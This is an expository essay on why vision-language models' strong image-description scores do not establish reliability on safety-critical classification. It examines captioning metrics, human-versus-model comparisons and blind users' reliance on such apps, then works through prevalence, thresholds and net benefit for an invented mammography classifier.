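# Transferring evaluation results from low-stakes to safety-critical AI tasks

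## Describing, classifying and the argument from one to the other

An evaluation of an AI model measures how well the model performs one task on one collection of cases. Developers, buyers and regulators often need to know how well it performs another task, one in which a mistake can injure someone, and they may try to infer this from the first result. The transfer argument is this inference from good results on a low-stakes task to reliability on a safety-critical one. It has become especially tempting for images because recent models describe everyday scenes about as well as the best human describers do, as Murlidaran and Eckstein found in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026). It can then seem reasonable to let such a model look for tumours in mammograms, weapons in luggage scans or pedestrians in the view from a car.

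### Models and benchmarks

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, divides them into three components. A visual encoder typically cuts the image into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model produces the words. A fusion mechanism connects the two so that the numbers from the image can influence the words.

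The words come out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose that the answer to an image $I$ consists of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The model gives the whole answer the probability

$$P(a, b, c \mid I) = P(a \mid I) \times P(b \mid a, I) \times P(c \mid a, b, I).$$

A longer answer adds one factor for each additional token, so each token depends on both the image and the preceding text. After "a bowl of yellow", "bananas" is a decent guess whatever the picture shows.

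Researchers compare models with benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. People use the score to draw conclusions about the phenomenon, and construct validity is the degree to which the score supports those conclusions. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

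### Describing and classifying

In a description task, the model generates its own description of an image and selects what to mention. Captioning photographs is the usual example. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) told the online workers who wrote the captions for *Microsoft COCO Captions*, which became a standard collection, to describe "all the important parts of the scene" and leave out unimportant details. The instructions did not define "important", so each worker had to decide what counted.

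In a classification task, someone other than the model has fixed the question and the permitted answers (tumour or no tumour, weapon or no weapon), and the model must assign every case to one of these classes. Classification is high-stakes when a wrong class can cause serious harm. The same vision-language model can attempt both description and classification, because the user only has to change the prompt from "describe this image" to a question with fixed answers.

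The two tasks differ most plainly in what an omission means. Chen and colleagues modelled a describer who mentions an object with probability $p$ when the picture contains it, and never mentions it otherwise. For "elephant" $p$ is high; for an adjective such as "bright" it is low. Suppose that a share $q$ of all pictures contains the object. It follows from their model that, among the pictures whose caption leaves the object out, the share containing it anyway is

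$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the missing word only lowers the chance that the object is there from 10% to about 5%. A classifier's "no", by contrast, is a definite answer that an examiner can mark right or wrong.

People rarely include some kinds of information in a caption. Someone who photographs a dog and a cat doesn't write that there are no parrots. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use this example to explain reporting bias, the habit of leaving out whatever the occasion does not call for. They asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the original COCO instructions, people noted an absence in 2 captions out of 100 and gave a count in 23. With instructions that asked for absences, those figures rose to 52 and 39. The describers could evidently see these things under either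 set of instructions. This bias matters for screening luggage or mammograms, where most of the job is stating that something is absent.

Models also differ from people in what they put into a description. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) used an image editor to erase one object at a time from 307 photographs and collected descriptions of every version from 227 people and 19 models. They converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how far each erasure shifted them. The object whose removal caused the largest shift counted as the most important. Two groups of people agreed on that object in 73% of scenes, whereas the models agreed with people in 57% to 65%. Large and central objects had more influence on the models' descriptions than on people's, and the presence of a person had less. This is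 evidence about what models prioritize in descriptions. A model may well detect a small object at the edge of the frame that its description leaves out, but that object may be the one a classification task is about.

Describing and answering occur together in ordinary use. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people a phone app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then took questions about it. It invented nothing in 91.8% of its descriptions, and it fully and correctly answered 56.6% of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs.

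The gap between those two figures is partly an effect of the scoring. A description lost marks only for invented content, so it could leave out anything without losing marks, while an incomplete answer or a refusal did not count as correct. Both scores register false content, and counting only that, the error rates were about 8% for descriptions and 22% for answers. That is still a large difference, but the questions were probably also harder, because participants tended to ask when they wanted a detail that did not stand out or the exact wording of a label.

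### Stakes

The stakes of a task depend on how much harm a wrong output causes, whether anyone can undo that harm, whether someone can check the output before acting on it, and who suffers the harm.

A benchmark that compares a model's descriptions with pictures would give the same mark to the same mistake, even when the consequences differ. For example, a model might describe a bottle in a photo album as "a white bottle with a red label" when the label is orange. The album's owner can see the mistake and correct it in a few seconds, and loses nothing by leaving it there. The model might also make this mistake about a bottle in the medicine cabinet of a blind user, who keeps painkillers in a bottle with a red label and a blood thinner in one with an orange label. The user cannot check the colour by looking, so takes the wrong drug. The user, rather than the developer, then falls ill, and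 the error is hard to reverse once the drug has been swallowed.

The description could also be true and still fail the user. If the cabinet holds two white bottles with red labels, the user needs the name and the dose, and a description that gives only the colours leaves both out.

These cases are realistic. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and about two-thirds said they would most often turn to AI to read a food label, identify a toiletry or identify an unknown item at home. When participants in the diary study asked about medicines, the app sometimes gave the wrong dosage, confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. The app said no mould was visible, but a friend nearby could see some.

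That friend made the error harmless, and users know how important such help is. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), blind participants described planning ahead to consult sighted people they trusted when a task was high-risk, and checking low-risk results only as the need arose. Without such a person, an error can go unnoticed. Nine participants in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) found some of their apps' mistakes hard to spot, and one said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

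European law uses similar criteria. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets out what the European Commission must weigh, from December 2027, before adding to the list. The criteria include the extent of the possible harm, how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, whether a person can override the system, and how dependent or vulnerable the affected people are. Under the Act, an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider a system's benefits, which can make a high-stakes use worthwhile. The four-part definition of stakes leaves benefits out.

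### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose a model looks at 200 photographs of pill bottles and must flag every one that shows the blood thinner. A pharmacist has read all the labels and confirmed that 20 bottles hold the blood thinner and 180 hold something else. The counts below are invented.

| | Blood thinner | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the bottle | 15 | 9 | 24 |
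| Model does not flag it | 5 | 171 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases having the condition that are flagged by the classifier. Here the condition is "holds the blood thinner". The model flagged 15 of the 20 bottles that hold it and missed five, so the sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the classifier leaves unflagged. The model left 171 of the other 180 bottles unflagged and raised nine false alarms, so the specificity is 95%.

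Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly, (15 + 171) / 200, or 93%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 85%. The two differ because 180 of the 200 bottles are harmless, so accuracy mostly measures performance on those. A model that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90% on these photographs but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as any classifier that always gives the same answer.

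### The five premises

The short form of the transfer argument is that a model describes everyday images as well as people do and will therefore classify safety-critical images reliably. This conclusion needs five premises, most of which usually go unstated, and does not follow from the observation about everyday images alone.

1. The description score measures whether the model sees correctly. The score usually comes from comparing the model's sentence with sentences that people wrote. The argument needs a close match with those sentences to mean that the model has got the picture right.

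2. A high average leaves few costly errors. An average can give a wrong shirt colour and an overlooked knife the same weight. The argument needs the mistakes behind a good average to be mostly of the harmless kind.

3. A model that describes well also classifies well. Here the argument moves from one task to the other, from choosing what to say about a street to answering, for every frame, whether there is a pedestrian in it.

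4. The model's correct answers rest on the image. Each token depends on the preceding text as well as on the picture, so a model can sometimes arrive at the right words from the text alone. Such an answer earns full marks in a test, but it would come out the same if the picture showed something unusual.

5. The conditions of use match those of the test. Conditions include the camera, the lighting, the mix of cases and the skill of whoever takes the picture. In product photographs taken by blind people, for example, Garg and colleagues measured the effect of blur, bad framing and rotation: the best of four models was right about 98% of the clean pictures and 75% of the flawed ones.

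If one of these premises fails, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs other support. In a weaker version of the argument, a good description score only makes reliable classification more likely. The premises can then hold to different degrees, and how much they support the conclusion depends on how far they hold.

The argument is understandably appealing because description tests are cheap. Almost anyone can say what is going on in a photograph of a bus, and Chen and colleagues gathered 1,026,459 captions from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A comparable set of mammograms would need patients, radiologists, biopsies and, in some cases, years of waiting to find out who developed cancer.

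The design of the models also encourages this inference. Vo notes that a single underlying model can caption, retrieve images and answer questions through different prompts, and lists medical image analysis among the applications. It is natural to suppose that such a model has one general ability to see, which any visual test will measure. We reason this way about people and are usually right. Someone who can describe a busy street in detail can presumably also tell whether the traffic light is red. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable safety testing before release has become harder to conduct. This makes it more tempting to rely on a good score that already exists.

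## How the accuracy of image descriptions is measured

A photograph of a bus has thousands of correct descriptions, so a description test has no answer key like an arithmetic test's. The first premise of the transfer argument is that the score still measures whether the model sees correctly. Researchers score the model's caption by comparing it with captions that people wrote, with the image itself, or with a list of the objects in the image. They also have another model rate the caption, or check which questions a reader can answer from the caption alone.

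These methods can disagree about the same caption. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a woman on the phone with captions from two models. One model produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" (the "bench caption" in the rest of this section), although the photograph contains no bench. The other produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone" (the "short caption").

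### Word overlap with human captions

The oldest measures count the words that a model's caption shares with human captions of the same image. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the best known. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that one person described the photograph as "a woman sitting on a wall and talking on a cell phone". Ten of the twelve words in the bench caption also occur there, all except "while" and "bench", which gives it 10/12, or 0.83. (A repeated word earns credit only as often as the human caption contains it. Otherwise "a a a a" would get full marks.) Seven of the eight words in the short caption match, which gives 0.88. BLEU then multiplies the score of any caption shorter than the human one by

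$$e^{1 - r/c},$$

where $r$ is the number of words in the human caption and $c$ the number in the model's. Here the factor is $e^{1-12/8}$, about 0.61, and the short caption drops to 0.53.

The caption with the invented bench scores higher, at 0.83 against 0.53, and the word "bench" lowers its score exactly as much as the word "while" does. These are BLEU-1 scores, which are based on single-word matches. The more common BLEU-4 also counts matching sequences of two, three and four words, so word order matters too, but a false noun still has no special weight.

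Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed a measure that gives distinctive words more weight. A word or sequence $k$ in a caption has the weight

$$g_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_l h_l}\,\log\frac{N}{N_k},$$

where $h_k$ is the number of times it occurs in the caption, $N$ is the number of images in the collection, and $N_k$ is the number of images with at least one human caption that contains it. In a collection of 1,000 images, the logarithm is 0 for a word that occurs with every image and about 4.6 for a word that occurs with ten. "A" therefore counts for almost nothing and "bench" for a good deal. Each caption becomes a list of weights, and CIDEr is the average cosine between the model's list and the list for each human caption. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no weighted sequence in common. The calculation runs separately for sequences of one,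 two, three and four words, and the final score is the mean of the four results.

The correct caption still scores lower with the weighting. On the real photograph, with its real human captions, the bench caption has a CIDEr score of 0.87 and the short caption 0.54.

One photograph may not be representative, but Rohrbach and colleagues also studied the effect of training captioning models to maximize CIDEr. This training raised the TopDown model's score from 107.6 to 117.2 (papers usually multiply CIDEr by 100), but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. That share rose in three of the five models they compared in this way, stayed level in one and fell slightly in one.

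CIDEr measures, as its designers intended, how closely a caption resembles the way most people would describe the image. Those designers, Vedantam and colleagues, pointed out that the captions people like are often not the most human-like. A typical caption can also be false. People in photographs often sit on benches, so a model that guesses "bench" may match more human captions than it misses.

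The same design explains some odd results in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of captioning metrics by Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025). When they scored one human caption per COCO image against the other human captions of that image, the average CIDEr was 87.6. BLIP-2, a model that its developers had adapted to COCO captions, scored 146.0. BLIP-2 probably scored higher because it had learned to write the average COCO caption, which no individual person does, rather than because it recognizes what is in an image better than people do.

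At the other extreme, the long descriptions written by the model LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.3 on CIDEr. They averaged about 50 words, against about 10 for the human captions. The version of CIDEr on the COCO evaluation server multiplies the score from each comparison with a human caption by $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in length in words. A caption 20 words longer than the human one keeps about 0.4% of its score, however accurate it is.

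Researchers know about these faults, but many still report the scores. *RubiCap* (2026), a paper on training models to write detailed captions, includes them "for completeness" while acknowledging that they correlate weakly with human judgment. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (Cardia, Angileri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of descriptions of charts, diagrams and equations and found that they also relied heavily on word overlap.

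### Similarity of meaning

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, did without human captions altogether. Their measure uses CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of 512 numbers and a caption into another such list. OpenAI's researchers trained CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the web, so that the two lists point in similar directions when image and caption belong together. The score is

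$$2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0),$$

where $c$ is the caption's list and $v$ the image's. The factor of 2.5 is there only because the cosine rarely exceeds 0.4. Human captions of COCO images average 0.78 in the survey, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.31.

CLIPScore can reward a correct caption that uses unusual words, which BLEU cannot. But it gives one score for the whole caption, so a single wrong word may have little effect. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) took 37 accurate captions and used a language model to make one detail in each of them false. For each version of each caption, they used CLIPScore to rank 5,000 images by how well the caption fitted them. The false details lowered the right image's average rank from 17th to 31st, but a caption with a false detail still typically scored higher with its own image than with 99% of the others.

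Sentence embeddings apply the same idea to text alone. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the score is the cosine between the embeddings of the model's caption and a human caption. "Sofa" and "couch" count as nearly the same, which removes the worst unfairness of word overlap. But "sitting on a bench" and "sitting on a wall" are also close in meaning, so the bench caption would presumably lose little. The score reflects general similarity, and a small difference by that measure can matter a great deal to a particular user, such as the difference between two doses of the same medicine.

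### Ratings by a language model

A language model can also act as a judge. In CLAIR, it rates how well the caption agrees with captions written by people. In FLEUR, a vision-language model rates the caption directly, using the image. Some judges give separate marks for different qualities. *RubiCap* uses a ranking with marks for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and a penalty for invented content. A good judge with access to the photograph should mark the bench caption down for accuracy and the short caption down for completeness. Which caption scores higher then depends on how the designer weights the marks.

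Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, object that such judges tend to rate longer or more fluent text higher regardless of accuracy, and that their ratings change with the wording of the prompt. The supposedly human reference captions often come from GPT-style models as well, which makes the evaluation circular. According to *ITIScore* (2026), these ratings still do not match human preferences well enough.

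People don't seem to share the preference for length. Kapur and colleagues showed 30 participants pairs of equally long captions, one padded with empty phrases and the other containing additional facts about the image. Participants preferred the captions with more facts.

### Counting inventions and omissions

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, ignores style and counts invented objects. For each image they compiled a list of the objects that are really there, using both COCO's object labels and the human captions. A program finds the objects in the model's caption with the help of a list of synonyms ("player" counts as "person") and computes

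$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so it scores 1/3. The short caption scores 0, the best possible score. A second measure is the share of captions with at least one invented object. For the models of 2018, it ranged from 7.4% to 17.7%.

CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object. Guns are not among them, so it would not penalize a caption that described a lamp as a gun. It also does not penalize omissions or wrong colours, numbers or actions. A caption that names no objects, such as "What a lovely picture", is therefore scored as free of errors.

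The FOIL test checks whether a model or a metric detects a single wrong noun in a caption. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, took human captions from COCO and replaced one noun with another from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They replaced only objects that at least two people had mentioned, and never inserted an object that COCO's labels listed for the image. From the resulting false captions, they kept the one that a captioning model rated most plausible. When three people judged whether a single caption was correct, their majority answer was right 93% of the time.

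To test a metric, researchers give it the true caption and the false one and check which gets the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows these results, from the survey by Sarto and colleagues, along with how well each metric agrees with experts who rated captions from 1 to 4. Kendall's tau, multiplied here by 100, measures this agreement. It is the share of caption pairs that the metric and the experts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there were no ties, a value of 50 would mean that they ranked three out of four pairs in the same order.

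| Metric | What it compares the caption with | Agreement with experts | True caption scores higher (FOIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Human captions, by words | 30.8 | 66.2% |
| CIDEr | Human captions, by weighted words | 43.9 | 85.7% |
| BERTScore | Human captions, by embeddings | 39.2 | 88.6% |
| CLIPScore | The image | 51.2 | 87.2% |
| CLAIR | Human captions, by a language model | 48.3 | 81.4% |
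| FLEUR | The image, by a vision-language model | 53.0 | 96.8% |

FLEUR rarely misses a swapped noun, a real improvement on CIDEr. But agreement with the experts is moderate in every row, and a metric can do well in one column and less well in the other. The FOIL errors are also the simplest kind. Sarto and colleagues note that current models make more complicated mistakes, such as wrong relations between objects, and that tests for these are lacking. Most standard collections of human ratings also contain short captions, as *Rigel* (2026) points out, so they show little about how well a metric handles a full paragraph.

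CHAIR and FOIL detect only false content, so omissions must be measured separately. In *PoSh* (2025), annotators first mark the wrong words in a model's description, then the words in a correct description that have no counterpart in the model's. *CAPEval* (2026) breaks a human-written description into a checklist of small facts and reports coverage and precision separately. A single combined score can hide whether a caption has a problem with precision, like the bench caption, or with coverage, like the short caption. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), a paper on video captions, therefore treats invention and omission as separate failures.

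### Answering questions from the caption alone

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a caption can stand in for its image. A vision-language model describes the image, and a text-only model then uses the description to answer about 50 multiple-choice questions about the image. The test has 33,027 questions about 657 images, including everyday photographs, documents, online shop pages and scenes for robots.

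Most questions have an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the extra option earns $1/K + 0.05$, where $K$ is the number of ordinary options. With four ordinary options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 a random guess earns on average. Suppose one question is "What is the woman sitting on?" and the options are a bench, a wall, a chair and the floor. The bench caption leads the reader to the wrong answer, which earns 0 points, and the short caption leads to "cannot answer", which earns 0.30. The caption that leaves out the detail therefore scores higher than the one that gets it wrong, the reverse of what happened with BLEU and CIDEr.

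A description's score depends on how much detail the prompt requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1 out of 100 when asked for a very long and detailed caption and 54.5 when asked for a very short one. The model and images were the same, so differences in visual ability cannot explain the 36-point gap. Across all the models, short captions averaged 21 words and long ones 471. A plain request to describe the image in detail produced 317 words and nearly all of the improvement in score.

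Yang and colleagues also put the questions to the vision-language models directly, with the image in view. GPT-5 got close to 98% right, about nine points more than the reader got from GPT-5's descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, were 1.1 points apart when they had the image but 17.2 points apart when the reader had just their descriptions. So a model can recognize something in an image and leave it out of its description, and models that score similarly with the image can differ widely in how much they describe. The accuracy lost by relying on descriptions also depends on the subject. For GPT-5 it was 5.0 points on shop pages and 13.8 on the scenes for robots, where the questions concern such things as spatial layout and what one can do with an object.

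The answer key contains errors. Language models, including GPT-5, wrote the questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked them, and people resolved the cases where the two models disagreed with each other or with the key. In samples of 50 questions per subject, 95% to 100% of the final questions were sound. That is accurate enough to compare a score of 90% with one of 70%, but not to interpret the 2% of questions that GPT-5 was marked wrong on, because some of those may be errors in the key.

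*CapProbe* is a denser test of the same kind, with an average of 74 questions per image. Each question is tied to a particular region of the image. The regions include the background because a caption that gets the background wrong can still pass a test on the main objects. Huang and colleagues note that the absolute scores depend on which language model reads the captions.

### Models against human describers

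Murlidaran and Eckstein used sentence embeddings to compare models' image descriptions with people's. They collected 200 images, half of them random COCO photographs and half film stills of complicated social situations. Ten research assistants selected the stills by looking for scenes that raise questions about how people are interacting.

For each image, 20 online workers each wrote a description. Another 50 workers then voted for the best one. They saw an image with five of its descriptions, plus two descriptions of other images to catch voters who weren't paying attention. The description with the most votes became the gold standard. The next four formed the top-ranked human group, and the last four formed the bottom-ranked group.

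The researchers then collected descriptions from nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Four were older captioning systems and five were multimodal large language models, the most recent being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They scored each description, human or model, by the cosine between its embedding and that of the gold standard. A model that matches the top-ranked humans therefore writes sentences about as close to the winning sentence as the runners-up did.

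All five newer models came close to the top-ranked humans on both the photographs and the film stills. The older systems were level with the bottom-ranked humans on the photographs and clearly below them on the stills. For a still in which a nurse vaccinates a yelping boy, the 2017 system produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a GPT-4 model described an injection and the boy's reaction to it. The films might have been in the newer models' training data, so Murlidaran and Eckstein repeated the comparison with 100 images that had never been online and got much the same result.

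To check the score itself, human raters judged how similar some of the descriptions were to the gold standard. The embedding scores matched individual raters' judgments better than the raters' judgments matched one another. But the descriptions in this check came from three of the older systems, so it is less clear how well the score ranks descriptions that are all good.

Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the models' errors into five types:

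- In a detection error, the model misses a relevant object. The 2017 system overlooked a flashlight.
- In a recognition error, it notices an object but takes it for something else. A Gemini model took a lamp on the wall for a second gun.
- In a scene understanding error, it recognizes a relevant object but leaves it out. Gemini recognized a hospital ward and did not mention it.
- In a hallucination, it mentions an object where there is nothing of the kind, such as a frisbee.
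- In a spatial dependence error, its description relies on different parts of the image than people's descriptions do.

Only spatial dependence errors remained common in the newer models. To find them, the researchers covered a third of the image at a time and measured how much the description changed. They recorded an error when a model's pattern of changes resembled the human pattern much less than people's patterns resembled each other. The measure is coarse because it uses only three regions per image, and a description that relies on an unusual region can still be correct. But these errors are a reason to ask what a model's correct answers are based on, which requires different tests.

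The study found almost none of the other errors, which is impressive, but this result depends on how it defined and looked for them. An object counted as relevant only if the gold-standard description mentioned it. If that description was about a couple quarrelling in a kitchen, the study would not count a detection error when a model overlooked the knife on the counter. With the newer models, the researchers looked for errors in the images where the model's description differed from the human ones, so they could miss cases where a model misperceived something but didn't mention it.

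The prompt also included instructions to guess in one sentence what was happening and to leave out objects that do not help in understanding the scene. Leaving out such objects is sensible when describing a scene, but it would be dangerous when screening luggage, where a knife matters whether or not it helps to explain the picture. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that these models have reached human level on all perceptual tasks, and they cite work in which models struggled with orientation, counting and spatial relations.

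### Two errors in an average

Their figures also make it possible to work out how much a serious error changes the average. Descriptions without any error had a mean similarity of 0.71 to the gold standard. Descriptions with a recognition error had a mean of 0.411. Suppose that a model describes 100 images and makes a recognition error in two of them. Its average is then

$$\frac{98 \times 0.71 + 2 \times 0.411}{100} \approx 0.704,$$

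which is about 0.006 lower than without the errors. If both errors were lamps that the model took for guns, a security service that relied on it would have had two false alarms in 100 images, and the score would have fallen by less than 1%. For the average to fall by 0.05, about 17 of the 100 descriptions would need such an error.

Even 0.006 is probably too high for a current model. The two means pool all nine models, and the older ones made most of the errors and wrote weaker descriptions in general. One misnamed object in an otherwise good description should lower the score by less.

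Error-free descriptions lose 0.29 on average only because they differ from the gold standard in wording or in what they mention. In the example, these losses account for about 98% of the gap between the model's average score and a perfect 1. The model could offset the penalty for describing two nonexistent guns by wording the other 98 descriptions very slightly more like the gold standard.

### What a high score supports

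Metrics are very good at detecting a caption that belongs to another picture. Hessel and colleagues tested this with pairs of human-written captions, one describing the image and the other a different image. CLIPScore scored the right caption higher in 99.3% of the pairs and CIDEr in 98.1%. When both captions were correct, CLIPScore scored the one most people preferred higher in 56.5% of the pairs and CIDEr in 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

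The first premise therefore holds for the gist of a scene. A model that scores as well as the top-ranked humans on 200 varied images must be getting the main people, objects and events right most of the time, which the systems of 2017 often did not do. That can reassure someone who needs to know roughly what a photograph shows.

The premise is much weaker for details, especially those nobody had a reason to mention. Kamath and colleagues found that people rarely note absences in captions, so comparing a model's description with such captions hardly tests whether the model can establish that something is absent. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have detected the object but left it out of the description, as Gemini did with the hospital ward.

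CaptionQA comes closest to measuring what a model detects in an image, because its questions specify in advance which facts matter. But this also makes it less a test of description. To find out whether a model detects weapons, an examiner would have to include questions about weapons, and would learn more by showing the model the image and asking it those questions directly.

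## Why one accuracy figure cannot describe a high-stakes classifier

A model's accuracy at detecting tumours in a set of test images is not enough for a hospital to decide whether to use the model. Accuracy depends on how common tumours are among those images, and a missed tumour lowers it as much as a false alarm that leads only to a needless follow-up appointment.

Take an invented classifier that looks for breast cancer in mammograms, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

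### The same classifier at two prevalences

Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 1,000 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. It flags 450 of the 500 women who have cancer and 25 of the 500 who do not. About 95% of its flags (450 of 475) are correct.

A screening programme then runs it on 100,000 women, of whom 0.5% have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
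| Classifier flags the woman | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Classifier does not flag her | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Now only 450 of 5,425 flags are correct, or about 8%, although the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. There are 199 women without cancer for every woman with it, so flagging 5% of the women without cancer produces far more flags than flagging 90% of those with it.

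The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value. With prevalence $\pi$, it is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

The classifier flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. A flag is therefore 18 times as likely for a woman with cancer, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by 18. In the balanced test, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, a probability of 95%. In the screening programme, they rise from 1:199 to 18:199, a probability of 8%, which is high enough to justify a second image but too low to justify surgery.

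The classifier is correct for 95.0% of the 100,000 women. A program that never flagged anyone would have a higher accuracy, 99.5%, but would find no cancers. Never flagging anyone gives higher accuracy whenever most of the classifier's flags are wrong, because it removes more errors than it adds. For this classifier, most flags are wrong at any prevalence below 1 in 19, or about 5%.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, but it is 92.5% for the classifier in both settings, so it does not show that 11 of 12 flags in the screening programme are false alarms.

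### Choosing a threshold

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where someone sets the threshold for flagging a case. Most classifiers produce a score and flag the cases that score above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The table below adds two other thresholds for the same classifier, again with invented figures, as well as the program that never flags. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 50.

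| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (sensitivity 97%, specificity 80%) | 15 | 19,900 | 80.1% | 20,650 |
| Middle (90%, 95%) | 50 | 4,975 | 95.0% | 7,475 |
| High (70%, 99%) | 150 | 995 | 98.9% | 8,495 |
| Never flag | 500 | 0 | 99.5% | 25,000 |

Never flagging has the highest accuracy and the highest cost. The middle threshold has the lowest cost, although it is less accurate than the high threshold, which misses three times as many cancers.

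Many developers use a threshold of 50% by default. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, recommend choosing it to suit the decision instead, and the best choice follows from the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular woman has cancer, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, each compared with the right decision for the same woman. Flagging her is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving her unflagged has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

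$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN},$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the threshold for flagging a case is 1/51, or about 2%. Adding a third option, passing the case to a person, changes this rule because that option has its own drawbacks. The threshold should be low when a flag leads to a cheap and fairly harmless treatment, such as statins for someone at risk of heart disease, and higher when it leads to major surgery.

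Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the model is calibrated. A change in prevalence can destroy calibration. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities on the balanced test, where the odds of cancer are 1:1. In the screening programme the odds are 1:199, so a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of 0.5%, provided that images of women with cancer look the same in both places, as do images of women without it. To flag women whose real risk exceeds 2%, the programme would have to set the threshold at a score of about 80%.

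The rule also shows that maximizing accuracy to minimize harm assumes both errors are equally harmful. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where a miss may end in death and a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Treatment also harms patients who have cancer, so the net harm of a miss is the harm of death minus the harm of erectile dysfunction. The two errors are then equally harmful only if erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death, and few patients would agree that it is.

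Balanced accuracy also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. In the screening programme, one miss lowers it as much as 199 false alarms do, because there are 199 women without cancer for each woman with it. That ratio comes from the make-up of the population and is unrelated to how bad either error is.

The area under the ROC curve, a popular measure in medicine, is also insufficient on its own. It is the probability that a random case with the condition gets a higher score than a random case without it. It measures how well the scores rank cases, but a hospital has to pick one threshold, and the area does not show how many cancers the classifier misses at that threshold. Flores and colleagues had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, and the area under the curve was the most common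 at the health conference.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts hits and false alarms on one scale with the exchange rate in plain view. For $n$ cases and a threshold $t$ it is

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{n} - \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}.$$

If $t$ follows the cost rule, $t/(1-t)$ equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a miss. A threshold of 10%, for example, means accepting up to nine false alarms for each hit. With a miss worth 50 false alarms, the screening classifier has a net benefit of

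$$\frac{450}{100{,}000} - \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{4{,}975}{100{,}000} \approx 0.0035.$$

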